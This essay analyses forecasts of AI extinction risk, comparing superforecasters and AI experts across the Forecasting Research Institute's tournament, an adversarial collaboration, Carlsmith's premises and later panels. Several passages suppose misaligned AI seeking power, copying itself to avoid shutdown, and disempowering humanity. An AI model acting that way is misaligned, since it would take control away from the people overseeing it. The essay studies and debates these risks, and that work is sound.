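Another objection applies to both groups. Members of the public lowered their estimate of AI extinction to one in 30 million after the Institute showed them a list of rare events and asked for odds instead of percentages. Critics of high estimates have asked whether the experts' 3% is also a product of thinking in percentages. Both that figure and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is more than 100,000 times the public's second answer, might be. Because the Institute introduced the list and the odds format together, the survey can't separate their effects. One commenter proposed asking some people for percentages and others for odds on familiar events with a wide range of probabilities.

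The tournament's materials, which included earlier estimates of AI risk such as Ord's 10%, may also have influenced participants. One commenter suggested that the experts had stayed close to these figures while the superforecasters felt free to depart from them. A participant who had forecast 22% suspected that the figures had lowered people's estimates, because they saw 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to seem even crazier.

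### Combining the two groups

Someone who trusts both groups equally might take the average. The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. The alternative is to average the odds geometrically, which gives less influence to the larger number:

- The superforecasters' odds are 0.0038/0.9962 = 0.00381.
- The experts' odds are 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309.
- The geometric mean is √(0.00381 × 0.0309) = 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.1%.

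No weighted average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% can exceed 3%. If the superforecasters get a weight of w and the experts get the rest, the arithmetic average in percentage points is 0.38w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2.62w, which is highest when w is zero. A weighted geometric mean of the odds also lies between the two groups' figures.

If Alexander included his own 33% as a third opinion with equal weight, the arithmetic mean would be 12.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give only 3.7%. Equal weighting would also give him a third of the weight, which is a lot for one person against nearly 120 forecasters.

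Averaging opinions can give the wrong answer when people have different evidence. Suppose both groups had started at 0.1%, and entirely separate evidence had raised the superforecasters to 0.38% and the experts to 3%. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the two likelihood ratios, about 3.8 and 31, and arrive at 10.5%. But the groups had seen many of the same arguments, so this would count much of the evidence twice. The result also depends on the starting point. If both groups had started at 5% and come down to the same estimates, this method would give 0.22%.

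### What it takes to stay at 10%

The objections to the tournament are reasons to give its median estimates less weight, but they aren't evidence that AI will kill everyone. Someone who sets the medians aside still needs grounds for an estimate of 10%, and Thorstad would ask for those grounds just as he asks Ord.

Faster AI progress since 2022 isn't enough by itself to explain a 10% estimate of extinction risk. Alexander's later post *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034, and 75% by 2045, of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Those dates are much earlier than the superforecasters'. But even assuming AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was only 6%. To reach 10%, a person must also think that AGI is more dangerous than the AI experts believed, perhaps because an early arrival would leave less time to prepare.

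The superforecaster whose doubts about causality McCluskey had described later explained the sceptics' reasoning by listing about twelve things that would have to happen for AI to cause extinction. They included the invention of AGI, cheap and capable robots, governments handing over power, and a failure to notice or stop the attack. He pointed out that if each step has a 70% chance, the overall risk is about 1%, while at 90% it is about 30%. By the same arithmetic, someone who puts the risk at 10% must give each step an average chance of about 83%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% corresponds to about 63% per step.

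So a modest difference at each step can produce the whole disagreement. But the calculation depends on having the right list of steps. Some may be unnecessary, since an AI system might not need governments to hand over power if it could take it, and success at one step may make the next much more likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has to defend claims like these, and also the claim that fewer than 5,000 people would survive. One superforecaster, who put the risk at about 3% and called AI his main concern, thought this last condition ruled out a higher estimate.

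## Which group forecast better, and what a second attempt at persuasion found

When people argued in 2023 about deferring to the superforecasters, they had no results from the tournament to use as evidence. By mid-2025, answers were known for 38 of its short-range questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants' accuracy on these questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

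Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field did almost equally well. The Institute put the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The difference was not statistically significant.

Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. That improvement is a reason to trust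 the group medians over any one participant's number, though a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

### The results on AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to four results that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

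| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one result favours the experts' view of AI progress. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A combined ratio of two to four is therefore a safer estimate than the product of about 65, which would be strong evidence but assumes the results were independent.

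Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

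Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but the errors he lists are large. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Its AI agents had found the solution, which was checked by computer. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected a result of that kind until about 2054.

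### Does this make the experts right about extinction?

The most direct test is whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The Institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This weakens one argument for the low estimates. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, and that skill might have indicated accuracy about the world. So far, though, participants who were more accurate about the world have not tended to give lower estimates. Accuracy and risk estimates may still be related. Almost everyone in the tournament was a capable forecaster, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores differ so little. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with how dangerous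 an advanced AI system would be.

Even the separate AI results mainly concern the speed of AI progress. A forecaster who misjudged when a system would win a mathematics medal could still be right that such a system won't kill everyone. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by taking steady trends in capabilities seriously, and that their forecasts about politics and culture mostly turned out worse. An estimate of extinction risk depends on both kinds of forecast.

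The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the disagreement about timing matters. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median for extinction from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. This shared assumption narrows the gap by a little under a fifth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, but widens it in percentage points, from about 1.8 to 5.

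Experts who put the risk at 2% while unsure about AGI would raise their estimate on learning that it was coming early, as the superforecasters would. Giving the news only to the superforecasters would make the effect look larger, because their new estimate of 1% would be half the experts' original 2%.

The conditional forecast assumed only that AGI would arrive by 2070. A forecaster might think AGI much more dangerous if it arrived in 2030 than in 2069, so the forecast may understate how much very early AGI would worry the superforecasters.

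### The second attempt at persuasion

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned participants.

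The project addressed several complaints about the tournament. Over eight weeks, participants read background material and held discussions on video calls and in writing, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Scott Alexander's suggestion that tournament participants hadn't had time to absorb the arguments. They consider the result moderate evidence against it, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

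They forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

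### Where they disagreed

Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better cruxes were. A concerned participant with an estimate of 25% might see a 20% chance of a development that would lower it to 6.2%. Otherwise, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. A consistent forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A sceptic at 1% might have a 20% chance of rising to 3.37%, and would otherwise fall to 0.41%. Even after the more worrying answer, the sceptic's estimate would be far below the concerned participant's initial 25%.

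One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on AI alignment would go, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

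Neither group saw progress in many AI capabilities or the near-term economic effects of AI as strong cruxes. This matters for interpreting the 2025 accuracy study, because the sceptics had in effect said in advance that a run of surprising benchmark scores would not change their minds much.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced system, that fewer systems would develop goals leading to human extinction, and that society would respond better to the danger.

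This reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what humans did to other large mammals.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or leave people with very low well-being. Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

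The choice of outcome also made the groups look further apart than they were. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimated that extinction makes up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI, since an AI takeover could leave people alive. When the Institute asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's median was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe, so the definition explains part of the disagreement, but a very large gap remains.

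### What the unmoved sceptics show

A superforecaster from the original tournament argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the result should trouble the concerned side. The superforecaster reasoned that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade careful people who have spent many hours on it and have little to lose by changing their minds, it is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The superforecaster concluded that the case for a much higher figure must be weaker than its supporters think, but did not claim that the risk is one in a thousand.

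Another commenter objected that the Institute had picked these sceptics because they confidently disagreed, so their failure to budge is much weaker evidence than it would be from randomly chosen superforecasters. Some of the concerned participants also had forecasting records as good as theirs. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that people with low estimates could still have raised them by a few points if they had found holes in their earlier thinking, but they hadn't raised them. The superforecaster added that the tournament's original panel wasn't selected for scepticism, and it hadn't raised its estimates either.

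Together, the two studies are decent evidence that the usual arguments for AI risk don't persuade most superforecasters. It is harder to infer that the risk is low, because the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group either. In odds, the concerned group's median fell by only a quarter and the sceptics' rose by only a fifth. Counting only the sceptics' lack of persuasion as evidence requires some further reason to think they are better judges, such as the social pressure on people who work in AI safety.

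### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

The collaboration shows that the two sides disagree about what happens after powerful AI is developed, but a single probability of existential catastrophe can't show at which step they disagree. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI splits the argument into six premises, each assuming the ones before it. The company Good Judgment had superforecasters assess these premises, first alone and then as a team, with a final update in May 2023. Carlsmith compares their medians with his own original estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

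| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
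| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as an overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplied together, those probabilities come to about 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. The last three come to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters' lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, which concern what happens after people have built dangerous systems. Faster AI progress bears most directly on the first premise, which the superforecasters already thought more likely than Carlsmith did.

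Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. A group's medians need not multiply to its overall estimate, but critics also worry that long chains of premises lead people to give estimates that are too low, because they don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith points out that the sixth premise is partly an ethical question, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product only to 0.5%.

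On separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Like the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, they seem to think much of the danger lies beyond the usual forecasting deadlines.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly, because the reviewers' written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried. He accepts that he had to update a little, since he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had given higher estimates. He also notes that good forecasters may be best at deciding how much weight each consideration deserves, and their written reasons may not show this skill. If so, finding those reasons unconvincing is a poor test of whether to defer to the forecasters.

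### Newer panels

More recent surveys have found the two groups closer together on questions about the near future. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar estimates. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

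The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters had previously expected it later than the experts did.

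New timelines alone would not raise the superforecasters' extinction estimate to the experts' level. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. They put the risk of extinction at 1% if it did and 0.225% overall, which together imply a risk of about 0.11% if it didn't. The 2026 answers suggest a roughly 60% chance of AGI by 2070, although the definition of AGI has changed. If the two conditional risks stay the same, the overall risk becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%. That is nearly three times the earlier estimate, but only about a third of the 2% the experts gave in the post-tournament survey.

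The superforecasters are now more worried than the experts about smaller AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The post gives no superforecaster medians for that question.

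LEAP's experts gave such a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of progress. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts had said 12% and its superforecasters 2.13%, so the new estimate is, in ratio terms, almost exactly halfway between them. AI has since advanced faster than either group expected, so slow progress is unlikely to explain the lower expert estimate. A more plausible reason is that LEAP recruits more widely, including economists and industry leaders, whereas many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, similarly cautions that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

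AI models now make these forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast of four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, very close to the 2022 experts' estimate. One model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's short-range benchmark that July. But the models probably learned from much of the same writing on AI risk that people have read, so their agreement with the experts isn't independent support. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wants researchers to measure how much the models' success declines on less conventional questions. He and others had the same concern about the superforecasters.
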